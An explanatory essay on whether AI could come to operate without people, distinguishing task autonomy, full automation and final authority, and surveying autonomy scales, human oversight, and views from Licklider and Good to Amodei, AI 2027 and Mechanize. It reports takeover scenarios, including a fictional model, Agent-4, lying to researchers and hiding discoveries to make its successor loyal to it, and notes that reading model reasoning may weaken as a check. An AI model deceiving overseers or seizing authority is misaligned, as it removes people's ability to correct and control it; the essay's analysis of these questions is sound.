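# A future in which AI operates without people: whether it is plausible, whether it is desirable, and what role it leaves for humans

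## What it would mean for AI to operate without people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly carry out work from start to finish with little help from their users. Some forecasts extend this trend to a fully autonomous future, in which AI needs people neither to operate it nor to do any other work. In the strongest version, AI also decides where society is going. In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies publicly disputed whether such a future is plausible and whether anybody should want it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". The news site Axios then reported that executives were pushing back against the idea that humanity should cede some decisions to AI far more intelligent than people, a view its sources described as common inside the rival company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario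 Amodei, replied on 25 November that turning government over to AI would be "a terrible idea", in a statement that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints. Tensions were already high because autonomous agents that OpenAI had developed hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, that summer, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* recounts.

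Amodei complained that his critics had confused AI "running the world" with AI doing a particular job from end to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He described his view of the latter as mixed. The distinction is a good one, but it omits cases in between, such as an economy in which nobody has a job, which would be a much bigger change than a self-driving car but would not amount to government by AI.

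### Three senses of "without people"

It helps to separate three ideas. Operational autonomy means that an AI system completes a task without a person steering, approving or correcting it. Full automation means that machines can do every task people now do for pay, as well as people do or more cheaply, although people may still own the machines and make the laws. Final authority is the power to set a society's direction and reverse its decisions. People have it now, at least collectively, but could lose it to AI. A handover is a deliberate transfer of final authority from people to AI.

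A drug company's AI system might design a new cancer drug without human help. It would select the protein to attack, propose molecules, reject those likely to damage the liver and deliver a candidate. The system would have operational autonomy, but people may still do the rest of the company's work. Nurses and statisticians would run the trials, lawyers would deal with the regulator, and the directors could shelve the drug because they would rather make vaccines.

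In *The Silent Consensus*, a Harvard lecture published in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines a company without employees, whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories. If machines could staff every firm in this way, the economy would have reached full automation. The owners of a drug company might still choose which diseases to work on, and a legislature might still cap the price of its drugs. Ball treats the loss of control as a further step, which comes when owners and managers stop directing the business because their involvement only slows it down. Full automation does not even require operational autonomy, since a cautious owner could insist on reading and approving every molecule before the machines make it. The owner would do this unpaid, and a machine could do the checking just as well.

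People can lose final authority even if everyone keeps a job. Suppose a company employs thousands of chemists, but an AI system sets the research programme and no director, shareholder or court can overrule it. The online essay *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes something similar for a whole civilisation. In it, people work as assistants to the AIs, spending months answering phone calls from them and commenting on their documents, because the AIs have yet to master fields such as philosophy and still need advice from humans they trust. Here too, the AIs lack operational autonomy, since they cannot finish this part of their work alone.

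Even if AI runs a single firm, people keep final authority over society as long as a regulator can withdraw the drug's licence or a court can wind the company up. They would lose that authority only if AI systems came to hold the same position in the regulator, the courts and the legislature.

People who think hard about the subject combine the three in different ways. Ezra Klein, in a 2026 essay for *The New York Times*, doubts that work will disappear, because people are so good at finding things to do, but he can easily imagine machines gradually taking over the control and understanding of public life. He contrasts this with the hopes of Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who described a society with no jobs in which the proceeds of automated production go to real people. Evidence that AI can do more jobs would bear directly on Coxon's forecast but only indirectly on Klein's,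 which concerns who holds final authority.

### Levels of autonomy

Operational autonomy comes in degrees, and engineers have long graded it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Regulators and carmakers use a similar scale for driving automation.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, provides a helpful scale for AI agents, meaning software that uses AI models to take actions such as browsing the web or running code. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the role that remains for the user. To show that the levels differ only in design, the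 essay keeps the model, its tools and the request the same at every level. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summaries and code as the user works | Plans and directs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, divides the labour, takes over at any time |
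| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and stops to ask for expertise and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Does the work and stops only when it is blocked or needs a sign-off | Supplies passwords, approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the finished report and works around any obstacle | Reads the activity log, switches the agent off |

Further down the table, the user loses the ability to take over the work, and later the ability to influence it. At level 5, the only control left is an emergency off-switch.

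Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, separately from how capable it is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, but a mediocre one can run unattended on simple, well-defined work. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may still process sums all day unsupervised.

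Lassiter and Bent (2026), by contrast, describe autonomy in *Defining AI Agents* as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which brings it much closer to capability. The difference matters because if autonomy grows with capability, better systems will come to operate without supervision as a matter of course, whereas if developers decide how much autonomy a system has, someone is responsible for that decision and could have made a different one.

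The separation is only partial, however. In the test that Feng and colleagues propose, an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a user helps, at first only with approvals, then with advice, then with more, until the agent reaches that rate. The agent's level therefore reflects the least help it needs to succeed, which depends on how good the agent is and how hard the tasks are. Developers can design a capable agent to operate at a lower level, but they can raise a weak agent's level only by giving it easier tasks.

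*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) grades systems by the authority they have in a given project, so the same system may sit at different levels in different projects. The powers it considers include carrying out a task, breaking it into parts and starting it. The power to start a task is easy to overlook. Even a level 5 agent on the scale of Feng and colleagues starts from a request, though the request may come from another AI agent. A level 5 drug-design system, for example, would not itself have chosen to look for a cancer drug. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, uses "autonomy" to mean technical automation, without implying independent will.

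The off-switch does not settle who holds final authority either. It stops an agent but does not undo what the agent has already done. If a hospital system or a power grid depends on the agent, the person at the switch may also decide that turning the agent off would do too much harm.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second vocabulary, older and looser, describes people's role in a decision. A human is in the loop if the system cannot go ahead until a person acts, as when a chemist at the drug company must approve each molecule before the laboratory makes it. A human is on the loop if the system goes ahead by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when the chemist watches the automated laboratory at work and can halt a batch. Humans are out of the loop if the system completes the work without them, as when the laboratory runs all night and the chemist reads the results the next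 morning.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, makes similar distinctions. At the two lowest levels, the application needs a person's confirmation to proceed or to complete a task. At the next level, people have an overview of its operations and can correct or override its automatic decisions. At the highest level, labelled "human-out-of-the-loop", the application can operate more or less without intervention under normal conditions. That qualification matters because people tend to care most about control when conditions are abnormal.

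The loop terms and the five levels do not match exactly. A level 4 agent's user is in the loop for passwords and consequential actions, but at best on the loop for everything else. A person's position can also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt it more often, which amounts to moving from in the loop to on the loop.

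Companies also use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure the public, and there it can mean different things. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* identifies three common uses: a person gives the AI its instructions, the AI hands over to a person at key moments (as when a shopping agent needs payment details), or a person checks the finished work. Someone who types a request and accepts whatever comes back is in the loop only in the first and weakest sense, and has no control over what happens in between.

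Even a person with a formal veto may not be able to use it. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, a column in The Indian Express, points out that the law may still hold a person answerable for a system when she cannot follow its reasoning, check its conclusions or act fast enough to stop it. Such a person has little control. Speed alone can rule out human approval. Axios reports Altman's observation that nobody argues for letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but nobody objects to AI intercepting incoming missiles when there is no time to ask a person. He left open where to draw the line between the two. Human oversight therefore means people monitoring AI systems with a real ability to understand, correct and stop them.

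### Where the positions part

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated upwards. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that newer models are plainly more intelligent than older ones and will at some point pass people.

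In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei warns that this could make AI improve too fast for people to control or adjust to, and he thinks the process may need limits.

Some of what is described above could happen without either. A drug company could replace its last employee with machines that were only as good as its staff but cheaper. But both make the consequences more serious, and people who expect them soon tend to be the ones who worry about final authority.

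The positions differ over whether anybody would still pay for human work once machines could do it better. Amodei expects that people will want to keep doing some activities themselves even where AI is better at them, but wanting to do something does not mean they could earn a living from it.

People also disagree about what humans contribute to AI systems. If a chemist's judgement still improves the drug, the company has a reason to keep her that is independent of sentiment or law. But the Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that the material may be so complex that a user who gets involved introduces errors the agent would have avoided. Experiments are needed to determine how common each case is and which is becoming more common.

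Human oversight may not last even if people want to stay in charge, because AI systems may become too fast or too opaque to supervise. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said that reading the reasoning that models write out may become a less effective check as advanced models do more of their computation without showing it.

Whether such a future is desirable is a further question that forecasting cannot settle. Ball finds it difficult to describe how people would stay in control alongside vastly superhuman machines, but he rejects a future without human control even if the machines are kind and everyone is rich. Others who share his forecast think that such a future would be good.

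## Whether optimists and pessimists share the assumption

Some people expect AI to cure most diseases and end poverty, and others expect it to kill everyone. Several critics argue that both camps imagine machines that no longer need people, and disagree only about how the machines will behave. If the critics are right, much of the public debate has overlooked the question of whether anybody has to build such machines.

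### Three versions of the claim

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), written by economists, computer scientists and political theorists, made an early version of the claim about AI companies. It examined the stated aims of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook AI Research, which it considered the centres of power in the field. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, and it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

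Siddarth and colleagues found three commitments in such statements. The laboratories measure their progress against human abilities, which they aim to surpass. They also prize autonomy, so a machine counts as more intelligent the less human input and oversight it needs. Centralisation follows, because if a system looks more impressive when fewer people are involved in it, money and decisions will collect around a small group of engineers. Siddarth and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early language model. Microsoft put $1 billion into its development through OpenAI in a single year, with a staff of about 150. They estimate that the ratio of money to people was roughly that of Gosplan, the Soviet state planning agency, in 1975.

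The evidence that AI companies are committed to autonomy is uneven. OpenAI's definition mentions autonomy, but the stated goal of Facebook's laboratory was "Human-level AI", and Siddarth and colleagues found autonomy only in other work by its founder, Yann LeCun. Their argument also concerns what companies want to build rather than what other people fear.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended the claim to the pessimists. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they wrote that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They instead see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They support the comparison by citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a statement by OpenAI's leaders and a study of the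 AI safety community, but they do not examine these texts to show the resemblance. They say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition.

A looser version of this claim appears in the press. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) argues that the line between "boosters" and "doomers" is less clear than it looks, because both proclaim the technology's awesome power. That is true, but it doesn't show that both expect AI to operate without people. A technology can be very powerful and still need someone to use it, as a hydrogen bomb does.

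Dean Ball's version is about what people in the industry expect and have quietly accepted. He presented it in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, which The Harvard Salient, a student publication, reviewed. He supposes that the imaginary company without employees, described above, outperforms even human competitors that use AI, which gives its owners a strong reason to stop directing it. If this happens in firms throughout the world, people lose their primacy over commerce, and the market may come to serve machines' demands as much as people's, or more.

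Ball does not claim to know what would follow. In *The Silent Consensus*, the essay he adapted from the lecture, he says that machines that regard people highly might make them rich, that people might slowly become irrelevant, or that a few people might hold extraordinary power over the rest. Human primacy ends in all of these outcomes, and he calls this common element the "silent consensus". According to the Harvard Salient, he said that many people in the industry think the best case is a world in which AI makes the economic and political decisions.

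This version is the hardest to check because Ball himself says people mostly whisper the consensus or leave it unsaid, so a critic cannot refute it by pointing to what they publish. The Axios report that a similar view was common inside Anthropic gives him some support, although Anthropic's chief executive denied wanting any such thing. Ball also works for Anthropic's main rival, though he was speaking for himself.

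Siddarth and colleagues criticise a goal, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a view of what AI is, and Ball criticises an expectation, so a text can fit one of the three versions and not the others.

### Licklider and Good

Readers can check whether a published text describes AI that completes tasks unaided (operational autonomy), does all paid work (full automation) or holds final authority.

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later funded much of the early research on interactive computing, is a good first test because he argued for partnership. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) compares people and computers to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other to survive. Licklider had recorded his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He searched for information, converted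 other people's measurements into comparable form, and plotted graphs or told an assistant how to plot them. He thought computers could take over this work, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with very unlikely situations.

Licklider thought the symbiosis of people and computers was probably temporary. He considered it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of what it does, and he was willing to concede the distant future of thinking to "machines alone". A study group on Air Force research problems had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider thought this left about five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, although he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He also qualified his statement that people would set the goals with the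 words "at least in the early years".

Licklider's concession shows that someone can argue for partnership and still believe that machines will eventually work without people. It is limited evidence, though, because he made it partly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, and he was writing about intellectual work, not employment or government.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, expected the machines much sooner and guessed 1978. Good (1962) supposed in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that engineers would begin with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they could match a human baby, and for a little more, the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would advance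 explosively, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

Good also expected the machines to design robots efficient enough to cause unemployment, so he went part of the way towards predicting full automation. But he left people in charge of the robots, and the main machines would offer political and economic suggestions. Sooner or later, he thought, there should be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. He joked that the suggestions would work if they were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". Yet a government that always follows a machine's advice has given up most of its authority, even if no law has changed.

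Good (1966) opened by saying that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first such machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us" how to control it.

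People often leave out that condition when they repeat the sentence, as Gizmodo does where it first quotes it. The omission makes Good sound as though he simply expected machines to take over from people. He thought that machines would surpass people at invention but left open whether people would stay in control, so the full sentence is both optimistic and pessimistic.

### Three recent texts

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), perhaps the best-known hopeful account by the head of an AI company, assumes operational autonomy from the start. It describes an AI that can take on tasks lasting days or weeks and complete them much as a capable employee would.

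In a passage that societas.online quotes, Amodei says that comparative advantage will at first keep workers relevant and make them more productive. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that a less capable worker does best to specialise in whatever she is least bad at, because the more capable one cannot do everything at once. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary, for example, still does better to operate and leave the typing to him. In the long run, though, Amodei thinks AI will become so broadly effective and so cheap that comparative advantage will no longer protect workers.

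*Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (Manton, 2024) quotes Amodei's argument that a task does not become meaningless just because an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and they greatly enjoy activities that produce nothing of economic value. This is a reason not to despair if jobs disappear, not a prediction that they will survive.

The essay nevertheless seems to leave final authority with people. Amodei wants democratic governments to use better AI to counter autocracies' propaganda. He also worries that some people will opt out of AI's benefits, as some refuse vaccines (quoted with commentary in North, 2025). These remarks would make little sense if AI were in charge, since they assume that governments can still act and the public can still refuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei later described the essay as the dream of a civilisation that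 had already dealt with the risks. The essay describes a goal but gives little indication of how likely people are to reach it.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up AI research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and scrapped the draft and started again many times. They then added a second, more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

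In the race ending, AI systems from the United States and China reach a compromise with each other and cover the Earth with datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders. Humanity survives only as genomes and brain scans in a memory bank. In a parody of human oversight, bioengineered creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, sit in offices looking at readouts and excitedly approving of everything. This ending includes operational autonomy, full automation and the loss of final authority, and fits the critics' claim better than any of the other texts.

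The slowdown ending fits the claim less well. OpenBrain's Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Researchers discover that the company's most advanced model, Agent-4, has been lying to them and hiding its discoveries so that it can make its successor loyal to itself. They shut it down and build models that have to reason in English, which people can read. The change slows research at first, since Agent-4 made AI research 70 times faster and its replacement makes it only 20 times faster. By February 2028, though, a later model is better than the top human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

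Here machines do nearly all the important thinking, but people still give the orders, through a committee of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials, including the president. Some people in the project fantasise about using the AIs to take over the world for themselves. Rodriguez and Cox, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

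*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes its forecast of human extinction conditional on someone building AIs far smarter than any human. *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the book's website, summarises the argument that researchers are trying to build such AIs and will probably succeed at some point. According to the page, current methods give people very little ability to choose what future these AIs would steer towards, and most of the possible directions are bad.

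Yudkowsky and Soares compare a good outcome to the prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Both, they argue, are too specific to come about unless something powerful steers towards them. But AI companies are trying to make their systems safe, whereas nobody is trying to breed purple whales, so the argument also has to assume that the companies' methods hardly work on minds much more capable than those of their developers.

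They do not think any of this has to happen. They believe humanity can stop developing AI and, with much more time, could even become able to build superintelligence safely. They describe themselves as more enthusiastic than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering and pharmaceuticals, and they expect a wonderful future if people avoid wiping themselves out.

The table sets the texts side by side. "Conditional" means that the author expects the outcome only if something else happens first.

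| Text | Kind of statement | AI completes tasks unaided | Machines do all paid work | AI holds final authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider, 1960 | Forecast | Rejects for an interim, concedes for the distant future | Silent | Leaves open after "the early years" |
| Good, 1962 | Forecast | Asserts for science | Asserts in part, expecting unemployment | Rejects |
| Good, 1966 | Conditional forecast | Conditional on somebody building the machine | Silent | Conditional on the machine not being docile |
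| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Goal | Asserts | Rejects for the near term, expects in the long run | Rejects by implication |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Forecast | Asserts | Asserts | Asserts |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | Hopeful alternative | Asserts, with people reading its reasoning | Asserts for nearly all mental work | Rejects |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Warning | Conditional on superintelligence | Conditional on superintelligence | Conditional on superintelligence |

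### Forecasts, goals and warnings

The critics tend to overlook the second column. A forecast is a claim that something will happen. A goal is something its holder thinks good and worth working for. A warning is a claim about what will follow if people do a certain thing, usually made to stop them. For example, an engineer may warn that a bridge will collapse under heavy lorries because she wants somebody to put up a sign, without assuming that lorries will cross it.

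Optimists and pessimists can largely agree about what superintelligence would lead to, yet disagree about whether anybody should or will build it. Suppose that a fully autonomous future can come about only through superintelligence. Its probability is then the probability that somebody builds superintelligence, multiplied by the probability that superintelligence, once built, leads to such a future. With invented numbers, an enthusiast who puts both at 90 per cent gives that future a probability of 81 per cent. Someone who shares the view of Yudkowsky and Soares might put the second figure at 95 per cent but hope that a treaty would cut the first to 10 per cent. If the treaty held, the probability would be 9.5 per cent.

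Optimists and pessimists both believe that AI could come to operate without people. A warning requires only that this be possible, whereas a forecast also requires it to be likely and a goal requires it to be good. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares, because they regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, as incoherent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about cannot arise.

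The criticism in *How AI Fails Us* does not apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who could fully agree with it about what companies should not be trying to build and still think the companies might succeed. Ball's diagnosis does not apply to them either, because they have not accepted the end of human primacy and want an aggressive international response to prevent it.

Readers can easily mistake a forecast like *AI 2027* for a goal. The AI Futures Project team write in its introduction that they are aiming for predictive accuracy and not recommending anything, and in a note that they hope what they depict does not happen. They have since published a scenario they would prefer, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that the ban holds. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade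 spent making AI safe, spreading power widely and keeping the process reversible. Keeping the process reversible is close to a definition of final authority.

Pessimists who broadly agree about AI's capabilities still disagree about whether people might keep final authority over superhuman systems. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, praised the AI 2027 scenario but considered only its race ending realistic. The writer thought the slowdown ending depended on "wildly optimistic miracles".

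The critics can fairly reply that a forecast can influence events whatever its makers intend. Siddarth and colleagues complain of self-reinforcing stories in which the direction of technology looks fixed. A government that reads about a race with China, for example, may decide to speed up its own AI development. That is a reason to be careful in publishing forecasts, but it does not show that the forecasters want the outcome or think it inevitable.

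### Hopes and fears that need no autonomous AI

The people considered so far all take very capable machines seriously, but many optimists do not. Palladium's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* (2023) opens at a dinner party of researchers, founders, investors and commentators. Everyone there is enthusiastic about AI except the writer, who thinks it will probably kill everyone. One guest insists that a machine is just a tool and that humans will always hold the decisive power. When the writer asks what would happen if people had to fight an intelligent program to shut it down, the guest looks at him as if the idea were absurd.

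This is only an anecdote, but it contradicts the claim that optimists and pessimists share the assumption. The guest was hopeful because he rejected the idea of an autonomous machine, and the writer was afraid because he accepted it.

Companies also promote a future in which people and AI work as partners. Speakers at an OpenAI event in April 2026 expected compassion, creativity and character to remain essential, and thought that AI could free people in healthcare, education and caregiving to concentrate on the human side of their work. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures*, which announced the programme that Ball works on, includes the principle that human institutions should keep the primary role in directing world affairs. Ball is an optimist about the technology who wants people to stay in charge, so he is himself a counterexample to a strong reading of his thesis.

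It is unclear how firmly companies hold such views. On 1 May 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* compares this with a 2017 blog post in which he argued that humanity could either fade away after giving rise to digital intelligence or work out how to merge with it. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been reassuring people worried about layoffs. The merger is hard to place in the table because, if people became part of the machines, it would be unclear whether AI was operating without them.

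Many fears about AI also don't depend on AI being autonomous. *How AI Fails Us* is pessimistic in this way, and most of its evidence concerns older and simpler technology. Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the rise in US wage inequality over recent decades, and describe companies that assign people opaque scores which determine their access to opportunities. In all these examples, people own the systems and profit from them.

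Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a more extreme case, in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He argues that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed this risk. That outcome may well require nearly full automation, but it doesn't require AI to hold final authority, because a small number of people could hold it instead. Misuse doesn't require AI to have final authority either, since a dictator who uses AI to watch his subjects wants the AI to obey him.

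AI can erode people's skills without operating independently. *Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, includes a warning that deepening automation is already weakening people's critical thinking. This can happen even when a person approves everything the system does, particularly if she has stopped reading what she approves.

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) argues that part of the danger lies in the word "superhuman", which devalues human agency whether optimists use it to sell AI or pessimists use it to frighten people about it. She writes that today's systems have no consciousness, feelings or sense of their place in the world. Calling them superhuman because they solve problems faster, in her view, treats a human being as little more than a problem-solver.

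At a conference in September 2023, she put this to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned that people may lose control to superhuman systems. She agreed with him that putting powerful and unreliable AI into infrastructure and defence is dangerous and that governments urgently need to regulate it, but she objected that he did not need the word "superhuman" to make the case.

Vallor is more persuasive about the word "superhuman" than about the danger. A machine with no inner life could still design drugs, manage a port or outmanoeuvre a regulator, and none of the three senses of "without people" requires it to feel anything. Bengio could drop the word and keep the same worry about control. But Vallor's point does not depend on whether he is right, because if people come to think of judgement as a slow and error-prone kind of calculation, they may hand decisions to systems that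 are not very capable.

### How far the claim holds

Some optimists and pessimists do share the assumption that AI will operate without people, and disagree only about what that would mean for humans. *Three AI Futures* describes a hierarchy by S. M. Sohn in which AI first assists people in business roles, then fills those roles, then runs whole companies and finally takes over government. Sohn regards the result as a utopia of "0-person" organisations, with food, energy and services at almost no cost and a basic income for people without jobs. *Communications of the ACM* treats the same sequence as a plausible path to human subjugation by uncaring machines. Neither the optimist nor the pessimist thinks this outcome requires AGI.

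The agreement is narrower elsewhere. Nearly all the writers in the table expect AI to do demanding intellectual work unaided, at least eventually or if somebody builds the machines. Fewer of them discuss paid work in general at any length. They disagree about final authority. Only the race ending of *AI 2027* has AI seize it, and its writers hope they are wrong. The sample also favours the critics, because every text in it is by somebody who takes very capable machines seriously. Including the dinner guest and Carvalho would make even the agreement about operational autonomy look weaker.

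Many optimists and pessimists, then, share a belief about what AI will be able to do. If that belief is right, Ball argues, people could lose final authority even if nobody wants them to. It would be enough for firms that keep people involved to lose to firms that do not.

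## The argument that competition will remove people from the economy

The founders of the start-up Mechanize think that firms without people will outcompete firms that employ them, and they welcome this. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, before founding the company in 2025 to enable "the full automation of the economy". In their launch announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *You Better Mechanize*, they valued the opportunity at about $60 trillion a year, the total wages of the world's workers. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, objected that the founders had no sensible answer to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing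 their work and consent. Kulveit sees much the same competitive pressure as the founders, but he thinks it could end in human extinction.

### Mechanize's case for full automation

Mechanize makes simulated workplaces in which AI agents can practise whole jobs, including the parts that lack clear criteria for success. Its founders do not expect those jobs to disappear at once. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted that AI would soon write most code while engineers moved on to planning features, testing and coordinating with other teams. They compared this with compilers, programs that already generate nearly all low-level code without having put software engineers out of work. Software engineering could therefore be among the first white-collar jobs that AI starts to automate and among the last that it automates fully. In a 2025 podcast,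 Besiroglu and Erdil expected an AI that could replace any remote worker only in 2040–45, which Mowshowitz thought far too late. Their argument that full automation is inevitable does not depend on the date.

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) begins this argument with the order in which technologies arrive. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, the invention tends to follow quickly, often from several people working independently. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the process that now produces the world's aluminium. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, about two years after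 the necessary computing power first became available, by the paper's estimate. Whole societies converge too. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed apart for more than 10,000 years, yet when they met in 1519 both had irrigated farming, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

Barnett and the other founders then argue that people will choose AI that replaces workers over AI that assists them. For example, a cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of cleaners. A robot that works alone removes this limit, because a factory can build a thousand robots for a thousand rooms. They think the same holds for virtually every job. They expect AI to assist people only while its abilities are limited. After that, they argue, firms that still rely on assisted workers will struggle, and countries that refuse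 AI will fall behind. They compare civilisation to a stream that barriers can delay but not keep from reaching the valley floor.

Simultaneous invention shows only that one inventor who abstains makes little difference. If Hall had not worked on aluminium, Héroult would still have made it cheap. The pattern does not show that governments acting together would have failed to stop both men.

Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI start-up Workshop Labs, also disputes the history. He writes in *Technocalvinism* that the peoples of Mesoamerica knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys but did not use it for transport, even though the Maya built an almost straight road more than 60 miles long. A civilisation can therefore leave a useful invention alone for centuries. The example is less helpful for AI, because no rival with carts was threatening the Maya, while the countries now developing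 AI are watching one another closely.

The founders welcome the result. In *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they accept that full automation could push wages below what people need to survive. Drago points out that Barnett had earlier put the chance of this at two in three within a century. The founders expect people to live on dividends, rent and government payments instead. They compare the future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and the state reserves most welfare benefits for its citizens, who can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. After full automation, machines would fill the role of the migrants and all of humanity that of the citizens. The founders calculate that if US output and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay adults an average of more than $150,000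 a year.

Barnett and colleagues expect governments to share the money because governments already do. In developed countries, public social spending has risen from less than 10 per cent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent. They argue that if rich people controlled politics, progressive income tax would have been abolished long ago. They concede that people who own almost nothing might starve, but consider the risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies.

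The founders also draw a comparison with child labour, which declined once machines had made families rich enough to do without it. But those children's parents still earned a living. After full automation, everybody would depend on investments or on the state, so states' reasons for looking after people would matter a great deal.

### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) agrees with Mechanize that firms that insist on close human oversight will lose to firms that do not, but disagrees about what people would lose besides their jobs.

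The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and governments mostly give people what they want, but not automatically. One reason they do is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason may matter more: these institutions cannot run without people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody else needs her work. In the United States, pay for labour amounts to about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending to about 70 per cent. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

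If machines do the work, both protections weaken. Employers can keep the business running through a strike, and a boycott has little effect when the people boycotting have hardly any money to spend. The damage may begin before the machines are ready, because students and employers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over.

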